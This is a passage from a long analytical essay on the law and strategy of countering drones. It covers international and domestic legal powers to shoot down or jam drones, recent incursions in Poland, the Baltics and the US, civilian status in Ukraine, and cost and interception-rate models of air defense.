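Many people who have to deal with drones work in countries at peace, where the rules on attacks rarely apply. Those rules are part of international humanitarian law, which takes effect when an armed conflict begins. Between states, that normally means one uses armed force against the other; inside a state, it means sustained fighting with an organised armed group. A hobbyist flying a drone over an airport or a smuggler flying one over a prison meets neither test.

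A few duties continue in peacetime, such as the legal review of new weapons. A wartime gun crew may destroy an enemy drone simply because it is a military objective, but a police officer at a football match needs a legal power to act and a threat that justifies using it.

Human rights law protects people on the ground when state agents shoot down a drone. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights allows state agents to use lethal force only when it is "absolutely necessary" for a purpose such as defending someone from unlawful violence. The European Court of Human Rights also examines how the authorities planned an operation. A commander at war may sometimes accept civilian deaths to save a headquarters, but police who shoot down a drone carrying phones into a prison have no comparable defense if the wreckage kills a passer-by, because nobody's life depended on the shot. They would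 have a much stronger defense if the drone had been carrying explosives toward a full stadium.

### Whether air law protects a drone

The 1944 Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, gives each state sovereignty over its own airspace. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into prohibited airspace, and killed all 269 people on board. In May 1984, governments adopted Article 3 *bis*, an amendment to the convention that forbids states to use weapons against civil aircraft in flight.

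Kurtpınar and Scott, two lawyers at Leiden University, apply the article to drones in *The legality of countering potential threats posed by drones* (2024). They note that the International Civil Aviation Organization's manual treats it as covering uncrewed aircraft. They ask whether the defender used a weapon, whether the drone was a civil aircraft, and whether it was in flight. Missiles, lasers and high-power microwaves count as weapons because they can damage or destroy their target. Taking over a drone's controls and landing it safely is closer to an interception, which the article permits. Jamming is harder to classify because a jammed drone may fall or fly home, depending on its programming.

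The article preserves states' rights under the UN Charter, including self-defense. Kurtpınar and Scott think this exception requires an armed attack by another state. Smuggling and airport disruption fall far short of that, so they conclude using weapons against most troublesome civil drones would be illegal.

There are good reasons to doubt that conclusion, which would seriously hamper police forces. It would bar a state from shooting down a terrorist's drone on its way to a stadium unless another state had sent it. The United States and several other governments have claimed since 2001 that self-defense also covers attacks by armed groups. Michael Milde, a former head of the aviation organisation's legal bureau, concluded from the drafting history that Article 3 *bis* protects only foreign aircraft, which would leave each state free to deal with drones on its own register. Kurtpınar and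 Scott reply that the text also covers domestic flights, but they acknowledge that its drafters were thinking of aircraft with people inside.

States' behavior is probably the strongest evidence against the strict reading. Governments have repeatedly passed laws that let soldiers or police destroy civil drones, and other governments have hardly objected. Such consistent practice can affect how lawyers interpret a treaty. The article will matter more once pilotless air taxis carry passengers, because uncrewed aircraft may then have people aboard.

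Under Article 89, the convention does not limit the freedom of action of states affected by a war, but the targeting rules and the duty of care toward airliners still apply.

### The drones over Poland

On the night of September 9, 2025, about twenty Russian drones crossed into Poland. Polish F-16s and Dutch F-35s shot down a few, and several airports closed, including Warsaw's main one. Many of the drones were Gerberas, cheap decoys made largely of foam and plywood. Russia denied targeting Poland, and Belarus suggested that jamming had sent the drones off course.

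Article 3 *bis* did not protect these drones. Under the Chicago Convention, aircraft in military service are state aircraft, and they may not fly over another country without its permission. Poland therefore did not have to establish whether each drone carried a warhead before treating its presence as unlawful.

How much force a state may use against such an intruder depends partly on whether it has a crew. If a crewed military aircraft has lost its way, the state usually contacts it, warns it, and escorts it out or makes it land. A Gerbera can't respond to a warning and has nobody on board, so a state can justify firing much sooner. The remaining danger is to people on the ground, as the damaged house in Wyryki showed.

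Lawyers disagree about whether the state also needs to invoke self-defense. If it does, the incursion must amount to an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice has distinguished from a frontier incident. Twenty drones that Russia sent to test Polish defenses would come closer to that threshold than twenty that strayed because of jamming, which might not meet it. But many lawyers think a state can enforce its sovereignty inside its own airspace without invoking self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter. That view fits what governments do. Poland asked its NATO allies for consultations under Article 4 of their treaty, not for collective defense under Article 5, and nobody suggested that it should have let the drones pass.

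The law differs when a state shoots down drones outside its own airspace. If Poland shot down Russian drones over western Ukraine before they reached Polish airspace, it would need Ukraine's consent. It would also be using force against Russia during a war, and Russia could argue that Poland had joined the fighting.

### New powers in Lithuania, Germany and Britain

Under air law, each country decides who may shoot at drones, and the European Union has no common framework for counter-drone measures. Several governments changed their rules after the incursions and airport closures of 2025.

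Lithuania made the simplest change after a drone carrying about two kilograms of explosives flew in from Belarus in July 2025 and came down on a military training ground. On September 23, its parliament authorized the army to shoot down drones that violate the country's airspace. Soldiers previously needed to know more about the threat a drone posed, but now they mainly need its location, which radar can determine in seconds.

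In October 2025, balloons carrying contraband cigarettes from Belarus repeatedly forced Vilnius airport to close. The balloons were uncrewed but apparently civil, so shooting them down raises the problem of Article 3 *bis* more directly than shooting down a military drone does.

In 2006 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the air force shoot down hijacked airliners, partly because sacrificing innocent passengers to save people on the ground violates their human dignity. The court found no such violation when an aircraft has no one on board, but the constitution still limited the use of military weapons at home. After drones closed Munich airport on two successive nights in October 2025, the cabinet approved amendments to two laws. One gives the federal police clearer powers against drones. The other lets the armed forces, when they assist the police, fire at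 a drone that appears to threaten human life or a critical facility if nothing else will avert the danger.

Britain concentrated on military sites, which had 266 reported drone incidents in 2025, up from 126 the year before. The Armed Forces Bill, introduced in January 2026, allows personnel authorized by the Defence Secretary to defeat drones that threaten those sites, without waiting for the police.

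A rule based on location suits Lithuania's border with Belarus, because few people have a good reason to fly a drone across it. It would work badly around a large airport. Kurtpınar and Scott cite a study by Eurocontrol, the European air-traffic organisation, which found that 91% of recorded drone flights near Riga exceeded the permitted height. Soldiers who fired at every rule-breaking drone there would be firing mostly at careless hobbyists. The German test avoids this problem, but it requires a soldier to judge an unknown pilot's intentions within seconds.

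### Who may stop a drone in the United States

The starting point in American law is the Aircraft Sabotage Act, 18 U.S.C. § 32, which makes it a crime to damage, destroy or disable an aircraft, punishable by up to 20 years in prison. The act defines an aircraft as any "contrivance invented, used, or designed to navigate, fly, or travel in the air", which plainly includes drones.

Other statutes cover less destructive methods. According to an advisory from the federal agencies for aviation, justice, communications and homeland security (FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS, 2020), seizing control of a drone may be aircraft piracy, breaking into its software may be computer fraud, and jamming its satellite navigation may violate a law on satellite transmissions. Section 333 of the Communications Act also forbids willfully interfering with licensed or authorized radio communications.

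In 2019, the pilots' association AOPA quoted two lawyers who found that the government had "not shown much interest" in prosecuting people who shoot down drones. Even so, a power company's lawyers and insurers are unlikely to accept a plan that depends on prosecutors not bringing charges.

Congress has exempted certain agencies from several of these laws. Under 10 U.S.C. § 130i, the armed forces may track, jam, seize or destroy drones that threaten a "covered facility or asset" in the United States. The statute, as amended in December 2025, covers facilities and assets tied to listed missions, including nuclear deterrence, missile defense and the protection of the president. Other closed military sites can qualify if the Secretary of Defense certifies them individually. The power expires at the end of 2030. A second statute, 6 U.S.C. § 124n, has given the Justice and Homeland Security departments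 similar powers since 2018.

The SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defense act for fiscal year 2026, widened the second statute on December 18, 2025. The two departments may now act whenever necessary to enforce the law or protect the public, not only to guard designated sites, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). State, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies gained their own powers against credible threats. Those powers last until December 31, 2031, according to an FCC order (2026).

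Under a rule in force since July 1, 2026, officers who only detect drones and warn their pilots can qualify online. Officers must take a two-week course at an FBI center in Alabama before they may jam, seize or destroy a drone, even in an emergency. According to Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026), a law firm's summary, an agency must give notice 30 days before an operation, submit a plan signed by a senior official seven days before, tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on its counter-drone system, and report any action against a drone within 48 hours. Knowingly skipping the required coordination can cost up to $100,000 per violation.

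These conditions are easier to meet for a scheduled event, such as a football match, than for an unexpected threat. Prisons and critical infrastructure sites can get a standing plan for up to 365 days, which removes much of the difficulty, but only where trained officers are available. By July 1 the center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies.

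Police jamming may also have a weak legal basis. The Act's exemptions, as they appear in the U.S. Senate's stand-alone bill, the *SAFER SKIES Act* (2025), cover the laws on aircraft sabotage, piracy, computer fraud, satellites and wiretapping, but don't mention Section 333. The FCC's *FACT SHEET* of July 2, 2026 nevertheless says police can jam drones under the Act without liability. The agency reasoned that Section 333 does not bind the federal government, and that police working under federal oversight share its immunity.

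CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, asked the FCC in August to reconsider. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) describes CTIA's argument that an agency can't create an exemption Congress declined to write. CTIA also argues that only the government's agents share the government's immunity, and that the July rule describes police as acting independently. The text of the exemptions favors CTIA. But Congress authorized police to disrupt the control of drones, and much of that power would be useless if disrupting a radio link remained illegal. A court might have to settle whether the police are exempt. The FCC's blanket permission to use the necessary frequencies was for 180 days from early July.

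### The closure of El Paso's airspace

Late on February 10, 2026, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ordered the airspace around El Paso, Texas, a city on the Mexican border, closed for ten days, but lifted the closure within hours. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the authorities had dealt with "a cartel drone incursion", according to Bloomberg Government's *US Says Cartel Drone Prompted Brief El Paso Airspace Closure* (2026).

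Anonymous officials gave reporters another explanation. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Pentagon had let Customs and Border Protection use a high-energy laser against a suspected drone. According to sources cited by DW, the FAA and the Pentagon had planned to meet on February 20 to discuss the laser's risks to air traffic, but the Army went ahead without the FAA's approval. ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026) quoted a source who said that the object was a balloon. The Associated Press' *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) reported that the first firing hit nothing. The accounts agree that a laser was involved and that the agencies were in dispute, but not on whether there was a drone.

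About two weeks later, soldiers used the same type of laser near Fort Hancock, some 80 kilometres away, against a drone that seemed threatening. The drone belonged to Customs and Border Protection, and the FAA closed more airspace. The weapon was a 20-kilowatt vehicle-mounted laser, according to C4ISRNET's *US military eyes high energy laser dome for domestic air defense* (2026).

The statute on military counter-drone powers helps explain why the dispute ended with the airspace closed. The Pentagon must coordinate with the FAA before any action that might affect aviation safety. If the Transportation Secretary reports an adverse effect, the Pentagon must consult about reducing it, but the statute doesn't give the FAA a veto over the weapon. Because the FAA controls civil airspace but can't stop the military from using a laser, it will tend to keep airliners away, especially when a beam can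 endanger pilots' eyes far beyond its target.

The two sides reached an agreement on April 10. The FAA (2026) announced that a joint assessment, following demonstrations in March, had found no undue risk to passenger aircraft when proper controls are in place. According to Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026), the agreement allows the use of counter-drone systems under conditions approved in advance, which should reduce emergency closures. The two sides could have reached this agreement before the first shot. The law didn't prevent the Army from using a laser, and a month of testing resolved most of the conflict with aviation.

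By September, the Army credited the laser with destroying 11 aircraft and cutting drone activity by 75% (Ryan, 2026, *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%*). These figures come from the Army, which owns the laser, and the drop may reflect smugglers moving to another stretch of the border.

### What airports, power companies and private persons may do

The new American powers belong to government agencies. An airport with its own police department may qualify for them, but a power company's guards can't. The rule excludes even contractors who work for the police. The warnings in the 2020 advisory therefore still apply to private owners.

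Civilians may detect drones if they choose the equipment carefully. Radar, cameras and microphones seldom raise problems under surveillance law because they sense the drone itself and don't read its messages. A receiver that decodes the signals between a drone and its pilot can reveal the pilot's location, but it may violate the federal wiretapping statutes. The advisory also recommends independent testing, since the FAA has seen significant differences between vendors' claims and actual performance.

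They may also harden the site with nets and cages over transformers, concrete walls around fuel tanks and a store of spare parts. Aviation law requires no permission for these measures, unless a structure is tall enough or close enough to an airport to require notice to the FAA. The Pentagon's counter-drone task force published a guide to these passive measures in early 2026. WaterISAC's *U.S. Department of War Publishes New Guidance for Physical Protection* (2026), from the water industry's security network, recommends the guide to private owners too. Guidelines from the federal infrastructure-security agency explain how to recognize suspicious flights and handle a downed drone safely, according to Defense Daily's *CISA Issues Guidelines To Lower Risks Of Drone Threats To Critical Infrastructure*.

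Owners can also move people indoors and call the police. A quadcopter flying at 15 metres a second covers 1.5 kilometres in 100 seconds, so police called when it first appears will usually arrive too late to protect the substation, though the call may help investigators. A company that wants drones intercepted has to persuade a certified police agency beforehand to adopt a standing plan for the site and keep equipment nearby.

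Private individuals have even fewer options. Someone who shoots at a drone over their garden risks a federal charge, and often a state charge for firing a gun in a built-up area. If the drone is about to hurt somebody, a plea of self-defense or necessity might succeed, but the shooter would have to make that case afterward. Photographing the drone, noting its direction and looking for the pilot are safer and often more useful.

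### The argument over wider powers

Supporters of wider powers argue that the agencies allowed to act can't be everywhere. The July rule's stated justification is that federal resources fall short of the threat. By June 20, with a month of the 2026 World Cup left, federal agencies had recorded more than 600 drone incursions into restricted airspace around American venues, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule* (2026). *Drones and National Security* (Wakefield, Inman and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 30 governors asked Congress to act in September 2025, and that the FBI announced arrests over an alleged plot to attack an event at the White House with drones in June 2026.

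Infrastructure owners have the strongest claim to go further, since police are rarely present at sites such as rural substations. FDD's *Designation-Restrict the Operation of Unmanned Aircraft in Close Proximity* (2026), a think tank's comment on flight restrictions around fixed sites, warns that cheap drones can carry explosives, incendiaries or conductive materials past a fence. Flight restrictions would make intruders easier to identify and punish, but wouldn't physically stop them. The Senate bill calls for a report within a year of enactment on whether police can fully protect critical infrastructure and, if not, how to extend powers to its owners. AAAE's *Airport Alert* (2025), from the association of airport executives, notes that the defense act includes the same review, so the report is due by December 18, 2026.

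The case against is partly about side effects. A jammer that blocks emergency calls from a crowded stadium could do more harm than the drone. CTIA wants jamming to begin with a carefully monitored trial and police to notify the affected network operators or get their approval before deploying a jammer. Powers to read drone signals and seize drones could also be used against journalists or protesters. The July rule forbids using them solely to interfere with people exercising First Amendment rights, but a crew can hardly tell from a radar track who is filming.

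The deeper objection is that when few drones are hostile, most of the drones a system flags can be harmless. Suppose that one of 600 intruding drones is an attack, and that a defender's system recognizes 95% of attacks but also wrongly flags 5% of harmless drones. (All of these figures except the 600 are invented.) The system will flag about 30 harmless drones and, most probably, the attacker, so only about 3% of the drones it flags will be hostile. Over a Ukrainian city during a night raid, where most of the approaching objects are attack drones, the same system would nearly always be right. A power to shoot that is sensible in Kharkiv could therefore lead to mostly mistaken shots in Kansas City. Trained soldiers make such mistakes too, as they did when they shot down the border agency's own drone in Texas.

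These odds matter less if the response does little damage. Taking over a hobbyist's drone and landing it safely only inconveniences the hobbyist, while gunfire may kill a bystander. So there is a reasonable case for letting trained staff at power stations and airports use takeover systems or nets under police supervision, and a much weaker one for giving them guns or wide-area jammers. However, takeover systems won't stop a drone that flies without a radio link, and a determined attacker would choose that kind.

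### Civilians who fight drones in wartime

In armed conflict, IHL replaces much of the peacetime law that applies to a civilian who fires at a drone. Article 51(3) of AP I protects civilians from attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A civilian who takes a direct part and is captured has no right to prisoner-of-war status and can be prosecuted for acts that a soldier may lawfully commit.

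The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for a civilian's act to count as direct participation in hostilities. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly or be an integral part of a coordinated operation that does. It must also be meant to support one side against the other. Shooting down an enemy attack drone ordinarily meets all three conditions.

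Self-defense is an exception. The ICRC does not treat civilians as taking part in hostilities when they use necessary and proportionate force to defend themselves or others against an unlawful attack. A farmer who fires a shotgun at a quadcopter that is pursuing him therefore stays protected. A man who fires from his roof at a Geran-2 is in a more uncertain position, because he can't tell from the sound of the engine where the drone is heading. He is defending people against a crime if its target is an apartment building, but if the target is an air base, he is defending a military objective against an attack that may be lawful, and so is taking part in hostilities.

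Reporting a drone is harder to classify than shooting at one. Since October 2022, Ukrainians have been able to report passing drones and missiles with a phone app called ePPO. The user points the phone toward the target and presses a button, and the app sends the target's position and direction to the air defenses. The ICRC's guidance treats passing on targeting information for a specific attack as direct participation, and a report that helps a gun crew find a particular drone fits that description fairly well. One can argue in response that a single report among hundreds adds little to what radars and microphones already supply, so the harm is not direct enough.

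Even on the stricter view, a civilian loses protection only for about as long as the report takes. A Russian pilot is unlikely to strike someone in those seconds. The more realistic danger is that Russian forces later occupy the town and find the app on the person's phone. They cannot lawfully attack someone for a report that ended months ago, but they might prosecute the person for it.

AP I lists warning civilians among the tasks of civil defense, and it protects civil defense personnel. A volunteer who sounds a siren or posts "drones from the south, go to the shelter" is doing humanitarian work. Sending the same observation to a gun crew is not civil defense, so an organization that does both would do well to use separate staff for each.

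Many of the Ukrainians whom reporters describe as civilians shooting at drones are most likely combatants under the law of armed conflict. Local volunteer units, including a group of women in Bucha, near Kyiv, work night shifts with machine guns on pickup trucks. In 2025 the government approved a trial that pays such volunteers up to 100,000 hryvnias (about $2,400) a month. They belong to formations that the territorial defense forces command, and AP I counts organised units as part of a party's armed forces if their command is responsible to that party. They may lawfully shoot at drones and are entitled to prisoner-of-war status, as long as they distinguish themselves from civilians as the law requires. The enemy may also attack them while they are serving, even when they are not firing.

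In November 2025 Ukraine went further and approved a trial scheme that lets companies running critical infrastructure form their own air-defense groups within the Air Force's command system. The members' legal status depends on how much control the Air Force has in practice. If it commands and disciplines them, they are probably combatants like the volunteers. If it only authorizes them to fire while the company gives the orders, they look more like civilians taking part in hostilities, who have fewer rights if captured. People deciding whether to join should be able to find out which status they would have. Giving members a uniform and a written place in the chain of command would do much to settle the question.

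The gun also places a lawful target near the power plant's workers. It is a military objective by nature, so Russia may attack it, although the plant beneath it does not become one merely because of the gun. Article 56(5) of AP I makes an unusual exception for weapons installed solely to defend dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. An attacker may not target these weapons if the defenders use them only to repel attacks on the site and the weapons can do nothing more. An anti-drone gun at a nuclear station could qualify if its crew did not fire at drones flying past to other targets. The exception does not cover substations, gas plants or coal-fired power stations.

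## What the law does to the balance between attack and defense

A legal limit on air defense matters militarily only if it lets more drones through or makes them more expensive to stop. Scholars of international relations discuss such effects in terms of the offense-defense balance. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) quotes a definition of this balance as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) compares how much each side must invest to win. Both papers are about computing and borrow the idea from military studies. A third, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), notes that the phrase can also refer to the damage attacks do or to states' incentive to launch them.

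These meanings can conflict. The 1972 ABM Treaty, for example, left American and Soviet cities easier to destroy, which was meant to make both governments less willing to start a war.

### What one interception costs

The cost-exchange ratio is the defender's cost of stopping one drone divided by the attacker's cost of building it. If the defender fires m interceptors at each drone, an interceptor costs c, the drone costs d, and P is the chance of stopping it, the ratio is

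m·c/(P·d)

Above 1, the defender spends more than the attacker.

CSIS's *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes* uses a price of $35,000 for a Shahed-type drone, within a range of estimates from $20,000 to $80,000. It puts a Patriot PAC-3 missile at over $3 million. American protocol is to fire at least two missiles, according to Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US*. Fighter jets from the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also shoot at drones with AIM-9X missiles, which PIR Center (2026), a Russian think tank, prices at $500,000 to $800,000. CSIS gives slightly over $1 million for a ground-launched variant.

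Interceptor drones are far cheaper. The Ukrainian Sting costs about $2,500, according to Just Security. Its maker says it can produce one for as little as $1,400, according to Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*, which gives the Sting a 90% success rate. The table also shows the result if only one in three interceptors succeeds.

| Defense | Assumption | Cost per kill | Ratio for a $35,000 drone |
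|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 | Two missiles, always successful | Over $6 million | Over 170 |
| AIM-9X | One missile, always successful | $500,000 to $1 million | 14 to 29 |
| Sting | 90% succeed | About $2,800 | 0.08 |
| Sting | One in three succeeds | $7,500 | 0.21 |
| Laser | $10 of running costs per kill | $10 | 0.0003 |

The jet-powered Gerans presumably cost more than $35,000, which would lower every ratio in the table.

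In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States and the Gulf states generally kept their Patriots for missiles and used helicopters, planes and short-range weapons against drones, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Using a Patriot against a drone is therefore unusual, though comparisons of cheap drones with million-dollar missiles often rely on the Patriot's price.

The ratio also leaves out the value of what the defense protects. Two Patriot missiles are worth firing if they save a $50 million radar. The Modern War Institute at West Point adds that armies buy air defense partly to keep aircraft away, a benefit that the price of each interception doesn't reflect. The ratio matters more in a long war, when a defender who pays 170 times as much as the attacker may run out of money.

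Interceptor missiles may run out sooner. Just Security reports that Lockheed Martin made about 600 PAC-3s in 2025, while Ukraine used about 700 in four winter months. *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (Reuters, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the war with Iran had also drained American and Gulf stocks. CSIS warned that the shortage may force defenders to take more risks to save missiles, according to *Recent fighting with Iran further draws down key US air defense stockpiles* (Arab News, 2026). *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) describes how Iran added to the strain by mixing attack drones with ballistic missiles.

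The laser's price is the most misleading figure in the table. The Lieber Institute article cites $1.45 a shot for South Korea's Block-I, and the UK government gives £10 for DragonFire. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Shipboard Lasers* explains that such figures are marginal costs, mostly fuel to generate electricity. They leave out the laser itself, its crew, repairs and research. The Pentagon was spending about $1 billion a year on lasers and microwave weapons in 2023, according to GAO, the congressional auditor.

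Britain's contract for two DragonFires is worth £316 million, or £158 million each, though part of that probably pays for development that later units won't need. At $1.30 to the pound, each laser would have to destroy nearly 6,000 Shaheds before its purchase cost per kill fell to the price of a Shahed. The per-shot price also excludes the guns or missiles needed in fog and storms, which GAO lists among the weaknesses of these weapons.

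Even if a laser never runs out of ammunition, it may not have time to stop every drone in a raid. Defense One (2024) reported that a beam needs several seconds on each drone at current power levels. If it needs five seconds, a laser with a range of three kilometres can shoot down 12 Gerans, or four jet-powered ones, from a raid that arrives all at once. One human operator who takes five seconds to approve each shot can approve the same number. DragonFire has shot down drones flying at up to 650 kilometres an hour in trials, but the trials don't show how many it could stop in one raid.

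### How many drones get through

Ukraine has the longest record. It stopped 98% of long-range drones in February 2025 but only 80% in October, according to Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI*. Kossov (2026) reports in *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%* that the rate then recovered from 80.2% in December to 90% in March 2026. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026) describe in *A war of drones* how interceptor drones began to work at scale that spring. The rate was still 90.1% in June, according to Kyiv Dialogue.

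Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones. It launched about 350 of them in June and 1,500 in July, and the share of drones that got through began to rise again. In the week of November 22 to 28, Ukraine shot down 871 of 1,126 jets, or 77%, and stopped 91% of the slower drones and decoys, according to h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026). Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* that this left 255 jets and roughly 70 others. Jets were under 60% of the launches but nearly 80% of the drones that Ukraine failed to stop.

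One weakness of the official counts is that they combine strike drones with decoys. *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (Anokhin, 2026) lists 5,131 launches that month, of which 3,065 were strike drones. Ukraine reported stopping 4,245 drones, or 83% of the total. If all 886 it missed were strike drones, it stopped only 71% of the strike drones.

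Anokhin calls those 886 drones "hits", but the figure is launches minus interceptions, so a drone that crashed by itself in a field may count as a hit. Ukraine also counts jammed drones together with those it shot down, so a jammed drone that fell on a house may count as a successful interception. This makes it harder to use the figures to weigh the military value of jamming against its danger to bystanders.

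Even rough counts show that attacking has become cheaper for Russia. Using data up to December 2024, when about one drone in ten got through, CSIS calculated a cost of about $350,000 per target struck, at $35,000 per drone. At the same price per drone, Anokhin's figures for December 2025 give a cost of about $121,000 per hit for strike drones. The true cost was higher, because this estimate leaves out decoys and counts some drones that struck nothing as hits.

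Large raids don't always do better than small ones. On the night of December 26, only 4.8% of 519 drones got through, by Anokhin's count, while the rate on December 11 was 45%. One reason is that crews get little warning of drones aimed at cities near the front. Russia also uses the largest raids to exhaust air defenses so that its missiles can get through.

Ukraine has done much worse against ballistic missiles. It stopped 41% of them in June 2026, Kyiv Dialogue reports, but only 8% from September to November, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). The shortage of Patriot missiles is a likely explanation for the drop, since the law on air defense did not change over those months.

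Israel reported the highest success rate against drones, over 99% in the June 2025 war with Iran (Israel Ministry of Defense, *Israel MOD Concludes Evaluation of Advanced Systems Performance in Operation Rising Lion*). The rate for ballistic missiles was 86%, according to FDD (2025)'s summary of the same assessment. The drone figure is plausible, since Long War Journal's *Israel sees increasing success against Iranian drones, drone and missile attacks continue* (2025) reports more than 1,000 launches by June 23 and identifies one impact. Distance helped Israel, because a Shahed takes more than five hours to fly 1,000 kilometres, which gives fighter jets time to find it.

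The UAE is about 100 kilometres from Iran at the closest point, roughly half an hour's flight for a drone. It still reported stopping 1,342 of 1,422 drones, or 94%, by March 8, 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *UAE fights off outsized share of Iranian attacks* (2026). Qatar had stopped only 24 of 39 by March 3, according to figures collected by Reuters (2026), though 39 drones are too few to judge its defenses by.

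According to Barton's *Iran conflict 2026*, the UAE then stopped publishing interceptions and gave only the number of drones it had "engaged", which had reached 1,977 by March 31. In an X post quoted by Breaking Defense, Brian Carter of the American Enterprise Institute suggested that the UAE stopped because Iran can infer from each published interception that the UAE has one interceptor fewer. CSIS adds that nobody in the US government had independently verified the Gulf figures and that they may include American interceptions. The best numbers from this war therefore cover its first ten days, when the defenders had the most interceptors.

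### A raid against three layers

A simple model shows when a legal limit would change such rates. All its numbers are invented. Suppose that 100 drones attack a city. Jamming stops 40% of them, guns stop half of the rest, and interceptor drones, fired one at each remaining target, stop 60% of what is left. The number that get through is

100 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12

If the duties toward people on the ground rule out jamming over this city, 20 drones get through. If the army may jam but a person must approve each interceptor, and there is time for only 15 approvals, the interceptors stop nine of the 30 drones that reach them, and 21 get through.

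| Case (invented numbers) | Drones that reach the interceptors | Drones that get through |
|---|---|---|
| All three layers | 30 | 12 |
| No jamming | 50 | 20 |
| At most 15 interceptor launches | 30 | 21 |
| No jamming and at most 15 launches | 50 | 41 |
| Low cloud halves the guns' success | 45 | 18 |
| Only ten interceptors in stock | 30 | 24 |
| Anti-jam antennas cut jamming's success to 10% | 45 | 18 |

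Each legal limit alone lets through eight or nine extra drones, but the two together let through 29. Jamming reduces the number of drones the interceptors have to stop, so losing it matters most when the crew can't launch more interceptors. A government that assesses each rule separately could miss this combined effect.

For the last layer, let A be the number of drones that reach it, S the interceptors in stock and H the launches that people can approve in time. The battery stops, on average,

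0.6 × min(A, S, H)

A rule requiring human approval matters only if H is the smallest of the three. With ten interceptors left, 24 drones get through whether the operator has time for 15 approvals or 1,000. In the original raid, a second operator who can also approve 15 launches would remove the limit, as would earlier detection. A fixed cap on engagements, like those discussed in the talks on draft rules, would have the same effect as a low H, except that adding operators could not raise it.

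The harm from losing the jammers also depends on how well they work. Once the attacker has fitted better antennas, 18 drones get through with jamming and 20 without it, so a legal ban results in two extra hits, down from eight before the upgrade.

If the interceptors cost as much as a Sting, money hardly matters in this raid, because 30 of them cost $75,000 and the attacking drones cost $3.5 million. If the last layer consisted of Patriots fired in pairs, it would use 60 missiles worth at least $180 million, more than a month of Lockheed Martin's 2025 production. A commander would run out of missiles within a few nights, so supply would limit the defense long before the question of who approves a launch did.

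The model simplifies real defenses. It treats the layers as independent, although a drone that flies low to avoid radar may escape both the guns and the interceptors. It also treats a jammed drone as harmless. Its result is still within a realistic range. Euromaidan Press (2025) quotes an estimate from the British think tank RUSI that about ten of 100 to 150 Ukrainian drones reach a well-defended target in Russia.

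### Telling defense from attack

A legal limit may also affect whether states feel safe enough to leave each other alone. A state that arms for protection can frighten its neighbors into arming too, which leaves them all less safe. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the American political scientist Robert Jervis argued that this danger depends on whether attack is easier than defense and whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. If they can, a cautious state can buy defenses without alarming others, and a treaty can limit offensive weapons. He called the situation "doubly dangerous" when attack is easier and the weapons look the same.

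A fixed laser beside a power station is fairly reassuring by this standard, because it can't reach another country's cities. An interceptor drone is less reassuring, because a neighboring state can observe its range but not whether its software would also let it attack a truck. With a range of perhaps 24 kilometres, the drone could threaten an army across the border but not a distant capital.

Even a weapon that can only shoot at aircraft may help an invasion. In October 1973, Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles shielded its army while it crossed the Suez Canal. The purpose of a defense depends partly on the plans of the state that owns it, and inspecting the weapon cannot reveal those plans.

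In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe examined what happens when both sides invest more. In several of their models, extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a country with ten power stations but only enough guns to defend three gains little from the guns if the attacker can strike the other seven. Once all ten have guns, the attacker can no longer avoid them, and each additional gun makes a station harder to hit.

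This doesn't hold for every weapon. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that Garfinkel and Dafoe found large differences between military cases, with missiles likely to favor the attacker. The reason may be that more weapons get through as both sides grow, even if the percentage stays the same. In the layered model, if both sides become ten times as large, 12% of the drones still get through, but that is 120 drones instead of 12, attacking a city with the same number of substations.

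Ukraine's experience fits neither pattern neatly. Mass production of interceptors helped the defense in spring 2026, as the optimistic version predicts, but many of the interceptors already in production were too slow for the jets that arrived later. The theory covers changes in the amount of a given technology, but in this war the technology itself changed within months.

Interceptors that can also attack make the theory harder to apply, because the same purchase may add to both defense and attack. A government that buys 10,000 of them to protect its cities may also have bought 10,000 short-range attack drones. If its neighbor responds by buying attack drones, the government may face a larger raid because it spent more on defense.

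If a treaty exempted interceptor drones, states would have to trust one another's software or agree on features that inspectors can check, such as short range or a seeker that can't detect objects on the ground.

### The treaty that limited defenses on purpose

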